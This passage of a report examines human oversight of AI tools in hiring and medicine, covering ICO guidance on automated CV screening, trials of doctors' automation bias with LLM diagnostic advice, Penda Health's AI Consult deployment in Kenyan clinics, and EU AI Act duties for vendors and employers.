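Employers mainly justify these tools by the number of applications they receive. The ICO's *Key findings* give the example of a company that gets about 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. At five minutes each, reading them all would take 833 hours. That is about five months of one person's working time, but only about eight hours per hire. Eight hours is arguably a reasonable time to spend on hiring someone the company plans to train for two years, but it is too long for a shop hiring Christmas staff.

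Employers also told the ICO that the tools led to faster hiring, stronger candidates in the final stages and better retention, but they could not easily know how rejected applicants would have performed. Their other argument is that software is more consistent, since a tired recruiter may judge the three-hundredth application more harshly than the third, while software applies criteria that the employer can audit. This is an advantage if the software gives the same CV the same score each time, which Privacy International's two platforms did not. Consistent scoring also means that a single flaw affects every applicant.

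The ICO lets employers choose between meaningful human involvement for every candidate and openly automated decisions with safeguards. Nominal review is worse than either, because the employer pays a manager to click through rejections while the candidate gets neither a real human review nor the right to ask for one. Under the old law, employers who admitted to automating decisions had to find a narrow exception to a ban, which gave them a strong reason to call their tools "decision support". That reason is now much weaker.

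Being open about automated decisions could also make better use of staff time. Suppose the company with 10,000 applicants has a manager glance at each of the 9,900 rejected applications for 24 seconds, which takes 66 hours. If it instead told applicants that the software had decided, and 200 asked for a review, a trained recruiter could spend about 20 minutes on each in the same time. According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), she should have all the data the tool used, any further evidence from the candidate, and the power to change the result. If she often reversed rejections, the company would also learn that the tool had a problem.

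For this to work, candidates need to know enough to object. The draft guidance requires an explanation of the particular decision, as well as the general privacy notice. A useful email might say that software scored the candidate's written answers 58 against a pass mark of 65, mainly for lack of evidence of teamwork, and that a recruiter will read the application if the candidate replies within a week. Employers worry that such detail helps people game the system, but keeping the criteria secret offers limited protection if generic AI-written CVs already score higher.

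Relying on candidates to complain has drawbacks. Few have done so until now, and those who do may be the most confident rather than the most unfairly treated. The employer has a month to respond, or three in complicated cases, and someone else may have the job by then. It could keep a few interview places open until the reviews are complete. The recruiter doing the reviews should also read each application before seeing its score, since the participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment were free to disagree with the AI and mostly went along with it.

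## Doctors trained to question a language model

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read a description of a patient and suggest a diagnosis with reasons. A doctor is better placed to disagree with the suggestion than a recruiter is with a ranked list of candidates, because she has years of training in the subject and can examine the patient. But the suggestion is written in fluent paragraphs that read like a colleague's opinion. Some researchers worry that doctors will accept bad advice from these models, while others think rejecting good advice is the bigger problem.

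### Wrong advice for trained doctors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to phrase requests and how to evaluate the answers, compared with three hours of training for Allegheny County's screeners. For each case, the doctors could read or ignore a recommendation from ChatGPT and could use their normal reference sources. Half of them received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

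Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points, with a plausible range of 8 to 20. The top diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with sound advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice.

The average understates the effect of a bad recommendation, because three of the six recommendations were sound. If the doctors lost no points on those three, they lost about 28 points on the others. Only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the loss was probably even larger among those who read the bad advice.

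The marking scheme also magnified the effect of a wrong diagnosis. In Lahore University of Management Sciences' registry entry, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the best top diagnosis earns 18 points, a reasonable one earns 9, and each plausible alternative or relevant finding earns 1. A doctor who adopted ChatGPT's wrong diagnosis but reasoned well about everything else would still score badly. The researchers meant the errors to be subtle but identifiable by a trained doctor.

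The flawed advice was assigned at random, so the trial is good evidence that 20 hours of training do not make doctors immune to it. But every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the trial does not measure how much the training helped. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points or far more.

No group worked without ChatGPT either, so the gap combines the benefit of good advice with the harm from bad advice. If these doctors would have scored about 73 per cent on their own, the flawed set of recommendations neither helped nor harmed them overall.

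Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information harms reasoning whatever its source. A doctor who follows a mistaken chatbot might also follow a mistaken referral letter. The trial cannot rule this out, because nobody received the same errors from a human. A further trial could give another group of doctors the same wrong recommendations under a senior colleague's name. If they lost as many points as the doctors misled by AI, hospitals should probably teach doctors to check information from any source rather than to be especially suspicious of AI.

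A chatbot that a whole hospital uses can mislead far more doctors than one bad letter can. It may also be more persuasive. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes doctors more likely to accept a wrong answer, but found no study that tested this directly.

### A traffic light beside the advice

The Lahore team then tested a remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with optional advice from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. This time, every doctor was offered advice that contained errors in three cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, plus an accuracy rating and a coloured light for each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher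 than the others. The plausible range was 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be small or nearly as large as the gap in the first trial.

Three models determined the colour of the light by rating their confidence in the recommendation. According to the registry entry from Lahore University of Management Sciences, they were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 also gave the recommendation, so it was rating its own advice. The light was to be red if the models' average confidence fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100 per cent, and green if all three were completely confident.

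Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85 per cent and it suggests a wrong diagnosis. These invented ratings show what the doctor would see:

| How many models doubt the diagnosis | Ratings | Average | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 90, 50, 40 | 60 | Red |
| One | 100, 100, 60 | 87 | Orange |
| None | 100, 100, 100 | 100 | Green |

In the second row, averaging hides the rating from the one model that detected the mistake. A vendor could solve this by showing the ratings separately. In the third row, all the models make the same mistake, so the doctor sees a green light beside a wrong diagnosis and might have been better off with no light. The designers kept the usual safety warnings next to a green light, but only evidence from outside the models, such as a blood test, could reveal an error they all share.

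Shared errors may be more common in practice than in the trial. The researchers had planted the mistakes, so GPT-5.1 was rating advice it had not produced. A model is probably better at detecting mistakes in text someone else has altered than mistakes it would make itself.

The doctors saw the accuracy figure and the light together, so it is unclear which one helped. The 7.6-point difference combines all six cases, so it doesn't show whether doctors who caught more errors also became warier of sound advice. People can also treat colours as instructions, as seems to have happened with the child-protection teams who investigated more often when a score turned red.

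### What a course can change

To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to train some doctors and not others, then test both groups. Such trials seem to be rare, if any exist. The best comparison of trained and untrained users comes from a French middle school, where Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues tested a two-hour workshop on pupils aged 13 to 15 (*Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, 2026).

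The workshop covered how language models generate text and why a fluent answer may be wrong. The pupils then practised on tasks unrelated to the later test. They predicted whether a prompt (the request typed into the model) would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt. Two days later, 76 of them and 40 pupils who had not attended used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

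| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a weak prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using a weak prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |

The difference on good prompts could have been chance, so the workshop seems to have made pupils more selective rather than suspicious of everything. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and got modestly better marks. Their ratings of their own understanding of AI did not reliably predict what they did, which is another reason to test staff instead of asking whether they feel prepared.

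The school assigned whole classes to the workshop by timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. The researchers also left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. Asking a follow-up question about a science problem is also quite different from overruling a confident diagnosis, as a doctor might need to do. Still, the result suggests that short, practical training can change what people do, at least for two days.

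A course could also teach doctors where a particular model tends to fail. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, found that this kind of teaching helped people predict when a model would be wrong, but did not make them more accurate when they worked with the model. One likely reason is that someone can correctly distrust an answer and still not know the right one. A doctor who knows that a model is weak on rare skin diseases, for example, also needs access to a dermatologist.

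Lists of weaknesses also go out of date. On a set of school maths problems, Stringham and colleagues looked for topics on which a model was wrong at least one time in three. The older GPT-3.5 had five such topics, which accounted for 38 per cent of its errors, while GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11 per cent. As models improve, their remaining mistakes may fit fewer teachable patterns.

General warnings have had mixed results. Skitka's students knew that their aid made mistakes and followed it anyway. But Vicente and Matute (2026) report that warnings made people less likely to acquire an AI's biases in experiments in a medical setting (*Warning people about the risk of AI error*).

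Experience also seems to help, though not enough to solve the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence in the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
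|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted bad suggestions about twice as often as the others, and even they were wrong more than half the time.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that seeing AI predictions lowered accuracy by 12 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 9 points among those who had. When the system withheld some of its predictions, the experienced users recovered all 9 points, but the newcomers recovered only 3. The newcomers also missed many more true cases than they had without AI, possibly because they took a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. This is weak evidence for training, because clinicians who already use such tools may differ from newcomers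 in other ways.

### Doctors who turn down good advice

The opposite worry comes largely from a trial in late 2023. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US doctors up to six written cases. The half who could use GPT-4 as well as their normal reference sources scored 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 92 per cent.

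Either the doctors had failed to get good answers from GPT-4, or they had got good answers and not used them. Goh and colleagues leaned towards the first explanation. They had refined their own prompt over several rounds, while many of the doctors rarely used chatbots. The researchers suggested training doctors to write prompts or building good prompts into the software.

Several of the same researchers then tried the second option. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US doctors a version of GPT-4 with built-in instructions to analyse each case, compare its diagnoses with the doctor's, list where they disagreed and criticise each diagnosis. Some doctors saw the model's opinion first, and others wrote down their own first. The doctors had a short demonstration and a reminder that the model could be wrong, but no course.

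| | Goh and colleagues (medians) | Everett and colleagues (means) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 74% | 75% |
| Doctors with AI | 76% | 85% if the AI went first, 82% if the doctor did |
| AI alone | 92% | 87% |

Both trials used the same cases and marking scheme, and Everett and colleagues credit the improvement to their tailoring of the model. That is plausible but unproven, because no group in their trial used ordinary ChatGPT, and their doctors were more familiar with AI than the doctors tested a year earlier. At the least, doctors can gain a good deal from better software without a long course.

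The model alone still had the highest average score, but its lead over the assisted doctors was not statistically significant. Among doctors who answered first and then consulted the model, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36 per cent of cases and fell in 8 per cent.

Doctors are often advised to write down a diagnosis before consulting a model, to guard against automation bias. In the study by Everett and colleagues, the doctors who did this then pasted their answers into the chatbot along with the case, which apparently swayed the model even though it had been instructed to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the model answered first. A doctor who wants an independent opinion should record her own view and keep it out of the prompt until the model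 has answered.

### How current models compare with doctors

On written cases, the best models now clearly outperform doctors who work alone. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises an essay in the journal JAMA by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors, who collected the evidence:

- OpenAI's o3 put the right diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 complex real cases. Twenty hospital doctors managed 15.9 per cent on 302 of them.
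- A Microsoft system solved 56 difficult cases about four times as often as doctors did, at lower cost. The doctors had no colleagues, textbooks or internet.
- Google's AMIE, which interviews patients, took part in 159 simulated consultations. Assessors rated how it drew out the patient's complaints favourably 97 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for doctors.

AI companies have released stronger models since o3, so the gap on such cases is unlikely to have narrowed. These tests somewhat overstate the models' advantage, however. Doctors at work can consult books and colleagues, and most of their patients do not have conditions chosen for difficulty. In a written case, someone has also already decided which facts to record, which is part of the work of diagnosis.

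Similarly, a researcher who tested 21 models told Medical Economics in 2026 that the models still cannot reason from limited information as a doctor can. The AMIE result is evidence against this, because AMIE had to gather the information itself, though from simulated patients. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations, and that doctors matched or beat the AI in a few recent studies, for example on cases with unusual features.

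### When checking lowers accuracy

Emanuel and colleagues argue that once a model is reliably better than doctors, a doctor who checks its work will usually make the results worse. They cite a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, which found that combining people with AI improved accuracy when the people alone were better than the AI and reduced it when the AI alone was better. They also cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of doctors and AI did not beat AI alone. Two of the four authors have a financial stake in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

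The argument is easier to judge with a little algebra. Let p be the share of the model's answers that are right, r the share of those right answers that the doctor replaces with wrong ones, and c the share of the model's wrong answers that she corrects. Then:

accuracy after review = p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × c

Review helps only if the doctor corrects more answers than she spoils. This means that (1 − p) × c must be larger than p × r, where p is the share of answers the model gets right, c is the share of its mistakes she corrects, and r is the share of its right answers she spoils. If she corrects half of the model's mistakes, which is better than any group of radiologists did in Dratsch's experiment, and the model is right 90 per cent of the time, review helps only if she spoils less than 5.6 per cent of its right answers. If the model is right 98 per cent of the time and she still corrects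 half of its mistakes, that limit falls to 1 per cent.

An experiment outside medicine shows both kinds of mistake. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public to judge whether a tutor had praised a pupil effectively. The AI was right on 80 per cent of the items. The first row of this table follows from that figure and the other two rows:

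| Correct judgements | Tutors alone | Tutors shown the AI's verdict | Public alone | Public shown the AI's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 75% | 79% | 78% | 87% |
| When the AI was wrong | 48% | 34% | 46% | 25% |
| All items | 70% | 70% | 71% | 74% |

Anyone who accepted every verdict would have scored 80 per cent. The tutors resisted the AI's mistakes more often than the public did, but they also rejected more of its correct verdicts and did significantly worse overall. The columns without AI matter too, because even when people had not seen the AI's verdict, they were wrong on about half of the cases it got wrong. The first Lahore trial had no such comparison.

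The tutors were no better at this task than the public, so their experience may have made them more confident but no more accurate. Doctors do know more about diagnosis than the public, but Emanuel and colleagues report that in about three quarters of studies on the subject, people distrust advice from algorithms and override it even after learning that it is more accurate. They also report that highly trained experts do this most.

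A doctor adds most when she is right about cases the model gets wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, looked for such cases in about 1,600 questions, from factual research to spotting deception. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent of the questions. Choosing between the two answers by confidence raised accuracy only slightly, from 68.9 per cent for the AI alone to 69.3 per cent, partly because the AI was often as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. The participants were not experts, so a specialist in her own field would probably contribute more.

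A doctor contributes less if she relies on the same facts as the model. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, a theoretical paper from November 2026, shows that a more capable AI can make a human-AI team less accurate. Suppose a doctor and a model both suspect pneumonia because of the same shadow on an X-ray. If she treats the model's agreement as a second piece of evidence, she counts the shadow twice. The paper proposes training the AI to supply what the person lacks and training people to trust it the right amount.

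Human review can raise accuracy. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial, students with a language model made more accurate diagnoses than the model alone or students without it. *AI Consilium* (2026), a survey of the trials, reports that clinicians with a model generally outperform those without one, but that the effects vary and favourable results may be more likely to be published.

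Much of the disagreement comes from comparing doctors who use a model with either unassisted doctors or the model alone. Doctors who use a model usually do better than unassisted doctors, but usually no better than the model alone. A hospital that has to keep a doctor in charge, as current rules on liability and payment generally require, should care more about the comparison with unassisted doctors, while a country with too few doctors might care more about the comparison with the model alone.

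Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. A doctor who changes three minor diagnoses from right to wrong but catches one fatal illness has lowered the average, and may well have done more good than harm. The vignette trials had no real patients, so they could not compare the harm with the benefit, and they did not test whether a doctor who had followed a model could explain the diagnosis to the patient.

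### Losing the skill to disagree

Doctors who regularly use AI may become worse at working without it. Medical Economics reports that researchers have documented this among endoscopists, who use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Bainbridge described the same problem among industrial operators. This loss of skill matters most for a doctor whose job is to catch the model's mistakes, because she needs the same knowledge to recognise a wrong diagnosis as to diagnose the patient herself.

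The effect probably depends on how the tool works. Clinicians in Kenya whose AI checked their decisions learned to avoid common mistakes before it flagged them, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). A doctor who sees the AI's answer before thinking about the case gets much less practice.

Emanuel and colleagues treat loss of skill as another reason to expect human checkers to add less over time. Someone who wants to keep doctors in charge could instead see it as a reason to have them diagnose some cases without AI every month and compare their answers with the model's. This would take time. If the model is better than the doctors, it would also make some diagnoses less accurate, so it would be safer to use old cases than current patients.

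### Training against both mistakes

People who worry that doctors will follow bad advice would train them to look for findings that contradict the model, and would have them practise with planted errors. Others worry that doctors will reject good advice. They would show each doctor their own record, including every time that doctor overrode the model and was wrong. For some tasks they would remove the doctor, so no training would be needed.

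A course that pursues only one of these aims can set back the other. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje and colleagues, 2026) found in experiments that delaying the AI's advice and showing it only in some cases reduced overreliance, but people also disregarded correct advice more often. In the Lahore trials, half of the advice was wrong for everyone who received planted errors, so the trials could reward the same overcorrection. A doctor who learned from such cases to doubt every second recommendation would do badly with a model that is right nine times in ten.

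Practice cases should therefore contain errors at roughly the rate that doctors will meet at work, plus some extra flawed cases that the trainer identifies as extra. The hospital can then count how many wrong recommendations each doctor accepted and how many right ones she rejected. To find out whether the course works, the hospital could train half of its doctors first and give everyone the same test before training the rest.

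## Kenyan clinics that coached staff to use an AI checker

Penda Health, which runs 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, gave its staff a language model that checks their notes during patient visits. Penda trained them first, but they often ignored the model's most serious warnings. They acted on many more of these warnings after Penda fixed the software and began coaching people individually. Independent doctors then found fewer mistakes in the notes of staff who used the tool than in those of colleagues without it, although a later trial did not show that patients did better.

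Most patients at Penda see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship and diagnoses and prescribes without a doctor. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Vyonne Njeri, one of these officers, says her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to ask.

### From a button to a background check

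The first version of the tool, AI Consult, arrived in February 2024 and worked only when a clinician pressed a button. Use rose from 4 to 47 per cent of visits in eight months, as Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues report in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (2026). Staff gave a thumbs-up to 99.5 per cent of the answers they rated.

Clinicians were less ready to act on the answers. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), doctors reviewed 1,469 visits in which a clinician had pressed the button. In 62 per cent of them, the clinician changed nothing in response. The reviewers considered 115 of the model's answers potentially harmful. Clinicians adopted 58 per cent of these at least in part, but only 22 per cent of the advice that would have made their own plans safer.

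Part of this may have a simpler cause than automation bias. When the researchers re-examined the most serious cases, they found that the model had mostly failed to flag an error, such as a wrong treatment the clinician had already written down. A clinician can follow that kind of advice by doing nothing, whereas following helpful advice usually means changing the plan.

Some clinicians did not press the button when they felt sure of a diagnosis, so the second version, from January 2025, runs by itself. Whenever a clinician finishes part of the record, such as the history or the prescription, the software sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o without the patient's name. Penda's instructions to the model summarise local treatment guidelines and give examples of what deserves each colour:

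- A green tick means no concerns.
- A yellow bell means moderate concerns, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- A red pop-up means a serious concern. The clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing, but can leave the plan as it is.

The light in the second Lahore trial rated the model's own advice, whereas these colours rate the clinician's work.

### A toddler with anaemia

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, the 2025 study of the new version, reproduces the notes from several visits. In one, a mother brought in a two-and-a-half-year-old who had vomited four times. The clinician noted an inflamed throat and ordered a blood count, which showed anaemia with unusually small red cells, and a strep throat test, which was negative. The clinician entered one diagnosis, acute bacterial tonsillitis.

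A red alert flagged the anaemia and recommended looking for a cause, such as iron deficiency, possibly with more tests. The clinician added iron-deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis so that the child could be treated for it. The final notes list no further tests.

The alert did not flag the tonsillitis diagnosis, which stayed in the record even though the negative test counted against a common bacterial cause. A clinician who has just dealt with a red alert could easily assume that everything else is fine. Training therefore has to make clear that a case can still contain errors after its alert is cleared.

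### How doctors judged the errors

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The model ran silently for the rest, so that researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. The published total is 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579, apparently because someone swapped two digits.

The researchers drew a random sample of 5,666 visits and asked 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, to rate the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The doctors did not know which clinicians had the tool or that the study was about AI.

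From March, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. The study's figures imply that the doctors found diagnostic errors in about 29 per cent of visits with the tool and 35 per cent without it, and treatment errors in about 49 per cent with the tool and 57 per cent without it.

The doctors saw only the notes. When two of them rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than chance. Random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one. Longer notes are a bigger problem, because a clinician who asked how often a child had diarrhoea but did not write down the answer would look less thorough than a colleague whom the tool reminded to record it. By the end of the study, a typical note had about 600 characters with the tool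 and 490 without.

### What Penda did when staff ignored the alerts

Penda trained clinicians before the launch but did little to push them to use the tool in the first month, which it called the induction period. Its main measure was the share of visits "left in red", in which the model's last response on some part of the visit was still red. This share started at 35 to 40 per cent, about the same as for clinicians who could not see the alerts.

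Some of the causes were technical. The system slowed down when many people used it at once, and responses came too late to be useful until engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds. The model also raised alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) adds that clinicians often ignored red alerts because they did not realise how important the alerts were. The initial training had evidently not made this clear.

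That month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which the model raised several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because red alerts did not yet appear reliably.

From 1 March, Penda gave clinicians much more support:

- Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool's strengths and limits and coached others one to one. Training sessions used real cases in which a colleague had acted on a red alert.
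- Each clinician received their own left-in-red rate and saw how it ranked against other people's. Many were surprised by their position.
- Managers publicly recognised clinicians and clinics that used the tool well.

Coaches also changed when clinicians wrote their notes. Some had been typing them up after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, when an alert about the prescription was little use. Penda taught them to write notes during the visit and check the AI's response before moving on.

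| | Induction, from 30 January | Coaching, from 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| Visits left in red, with the tool | 35–40% at the start | Fell to 20% |
| Visits left in red, without the tool | 35–40% at the start | About 40% |
| Reduction in history-taking errors | 17% | 32% |
| Reduction in errors in ordering tests | 14% | 10% |
| Reduction in diagnostic errors | 6% | 16% |
| Reduction in treatment errors | 4% | 13% |

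The reductions are for clinicians with the tool relative to those without it in the same period. The 6 and 4 per cent reductions in the first column could be due to chance.

Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits in which the model's first response on at least one part was red also fell, from 45 to 35 per cent. It stayed between 45 and 50 per cent among clinicians without the tool. Unlike Allegheny County's screeners, the clinicians with the tool got feedback within seconds, but it was only the model's assessment and did not show whether the patient recovered.

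The coaching did not have a lasting effect on every clinician. By the end, the best tenth of clinicians left no visits in red, while those with the worst rates had worsened again. Visits also took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

Ranking people by unresolved alerts is risky, because an alert can be wrong. This table shows how often the doctors found an error, depending on the model's last response:

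| | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |
| Tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |

A red alert about a diagnosis was a useful warning, but more than half of the diagnoses that clinicians left in red contained no error by the doctors' standard. For tests, the alert's colour had no clear relation to errors. One clinician complained of red alerts for prescribing injections, even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. The easiest way to improve a ranking is to obey every alert, which would encourage automation bias. Penda could reduce this risk by having a senior clinician review some unresolved alerts and give staff credit for those they were right to reject.

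Penda, the employer, provided nearly all of this support. OpenAI supplied a general-purpose model and some advice, and the company behind Penda's record system helped build the tool. Penda wrote the instructions, tested them, trained the staff and tracked more than 8,000 model responses a day. A clinic without a quality team or good digital records would struggle to provide the same coaching, even if it bought the same model.

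### Whether coaching made the difference

The study cannot separate the effect of coaching on the left-in-red rate from the effects of practice and better software. The comparison with clinicians who lacked the tool largely rules out causes that affected both groups, such as a change in the season's illnesses. But all the clinicians with the tool were coached at about the same time, after a month's practice and soon after Penda had made the system faster and its alerts more sensible.

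Some of the improvement between the two periods could also be due to chance. The plausible ranges for the reduction in treatment errors were −3 to 11 per cent during induction and 7 to 18 per cent during coaching, which overlap. Penda could have tested the coaching by giving the improved tool to all its clinicians and starting the coaching in a random half of the clinics.

### A trial that followed the patients

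The 2025 study also asked patients how they felt after eight days. With the tool, 3.8 per cent were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent without it. This difference could be due to chance. About 60 per cent of patients did not respond.

A larger study of the effect on patients began that April. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Researchers phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Six Kenyan family doctors judged the possible failures without knowing who had used the tool.

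Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 per cent). After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool. The plausible range ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, which can happen when the groups are spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401, while at another they saw 90 and 585. News coverage described the 23 per cent as a decrease in treatment failures, although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool.

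The notes were clearly better. The six doctors rated 2,000 visits, and visits with the tool had about 70 per cent greater odds of a higher rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of notes.

The doctors also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92 per cent of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20 per cent of cases, partly in 57 per cent and not at all in 23 per cent. The doctors thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 28 per cent. The researchers added no incentives to use the tool because they wanted to test it under routine conditions. The trial therefore does not show whether patients would benefit if clinicians received the coaching given in spring 2025 and followed more of the good advice.

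### Why better notes may not mean healthier patients

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2 per cent to 1, which was a lot to expect. Even if treatment errors caused every failure, and failures fell by the same 13 per cent as errors did in the 2025 study, the rate would drop only from 2.0 to about 1.7 per cent. That is 12 fewer failures in a group of 4,700 patients, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

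Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The trial still makes a large effect unlikely, because the plausible effects range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

Many primary care patients also recover whatever the clinician does, as Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, notes in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. In one visit from the 2025 study, a clinician prescribed an antibiotic for a toddler with ordinary diarrhoea, then removed it after a red alert. The child would probably have recovered either way. The toddler with anaemia had more to gain from the right diagnosis, but the benefit might take months to appear, and the trial followed patients for only two weeks.

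Better care can look worse when it is judged by how many patients go elsewhere for more care. In the 2025 study, 8 per cent of patients who got inappropriate medicines did so, compared with 12 per cent of those who got only appropriate ones. Some of those given inappropriate medicines may have been satisfied because they got the pills they wanted.

The clinicians in the comparison group may also have been unusually good. Many had probably used the first version of the tool, and Penda already audited its clinicians' work and gave them feedback.

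Alternatively, the notes may have improved more than the care did. The researchers found no clear difference in whether clinicians used antibiotics correctly for fever, identified malnutrition in children or diagnosed high blood pressure. Some of these groups were small, but the blood pressure comparison covered about 5,600 adults, and clinicians with the tool diagnosed slightly fewer new cases. However, spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model, so at least some prescribing probably changed.

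### Who paid and what patients knew

OpenAI paid for the 2025 study and helped analyse the results. Seven of the 18 authors worked there, and the company selected the doctors who judged the errors. OpenAI stood to benefit from a good result for its model, but the doctors could not deliberately favour the tool because they did not know who had used it.

The trial was more independent. The Gates Foundation paid for it, and PATH, a global health non-profit where Mateen works, sponsored it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no part in the trial's design, analysis or publication. However, two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

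For the 2025 study, Penda relied on its general consent form, which covered follow-up calls and research on records with the patient's identity removed. An ethics committee decided that patients did not need to give separate consent. The form determined whose records the researchers could analyse but did not affect whether the clinician used the tool. The study's account of consent does not mention telling patients about the model.

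Patients in the trial were told before the visit that a tool that used AI would assist clinicians, but not whether their own clinician had it. They never saw the alerts.

A mother in either study might therefore never know that software had prompted her child's diagnosis. The clinician could still justify a diagnosis of anaemia with the blood count, which another clinician could check, but would have no such reason to give her for a prescription changed only to clear a red alert.

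## What the EU's AI Act asks of vendors and employers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns much of what the UK guidance of 2020 recommends into legal duties. For systems it classes as high-risk, vendors must explain their product and design it so that people can oversee it. Employers must put trained people in charge of it, and a person affected by a decision can ask for an explanation. In July 2026 the EU postponed most of these duties until December 2027 or later and weakened the one training duty that covers every AI system.

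The Act calls the vendor the "provider" and the organisation that uses the system the "deployer". An organisation that builds a system and puts it to use under its own name is also a provider, under the definitions set out in Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026). A hospital that built its own sepsis model, as Duke did, would therefore have both sets of duties, whereas the US rule on source attributes does not cover home-built tools.

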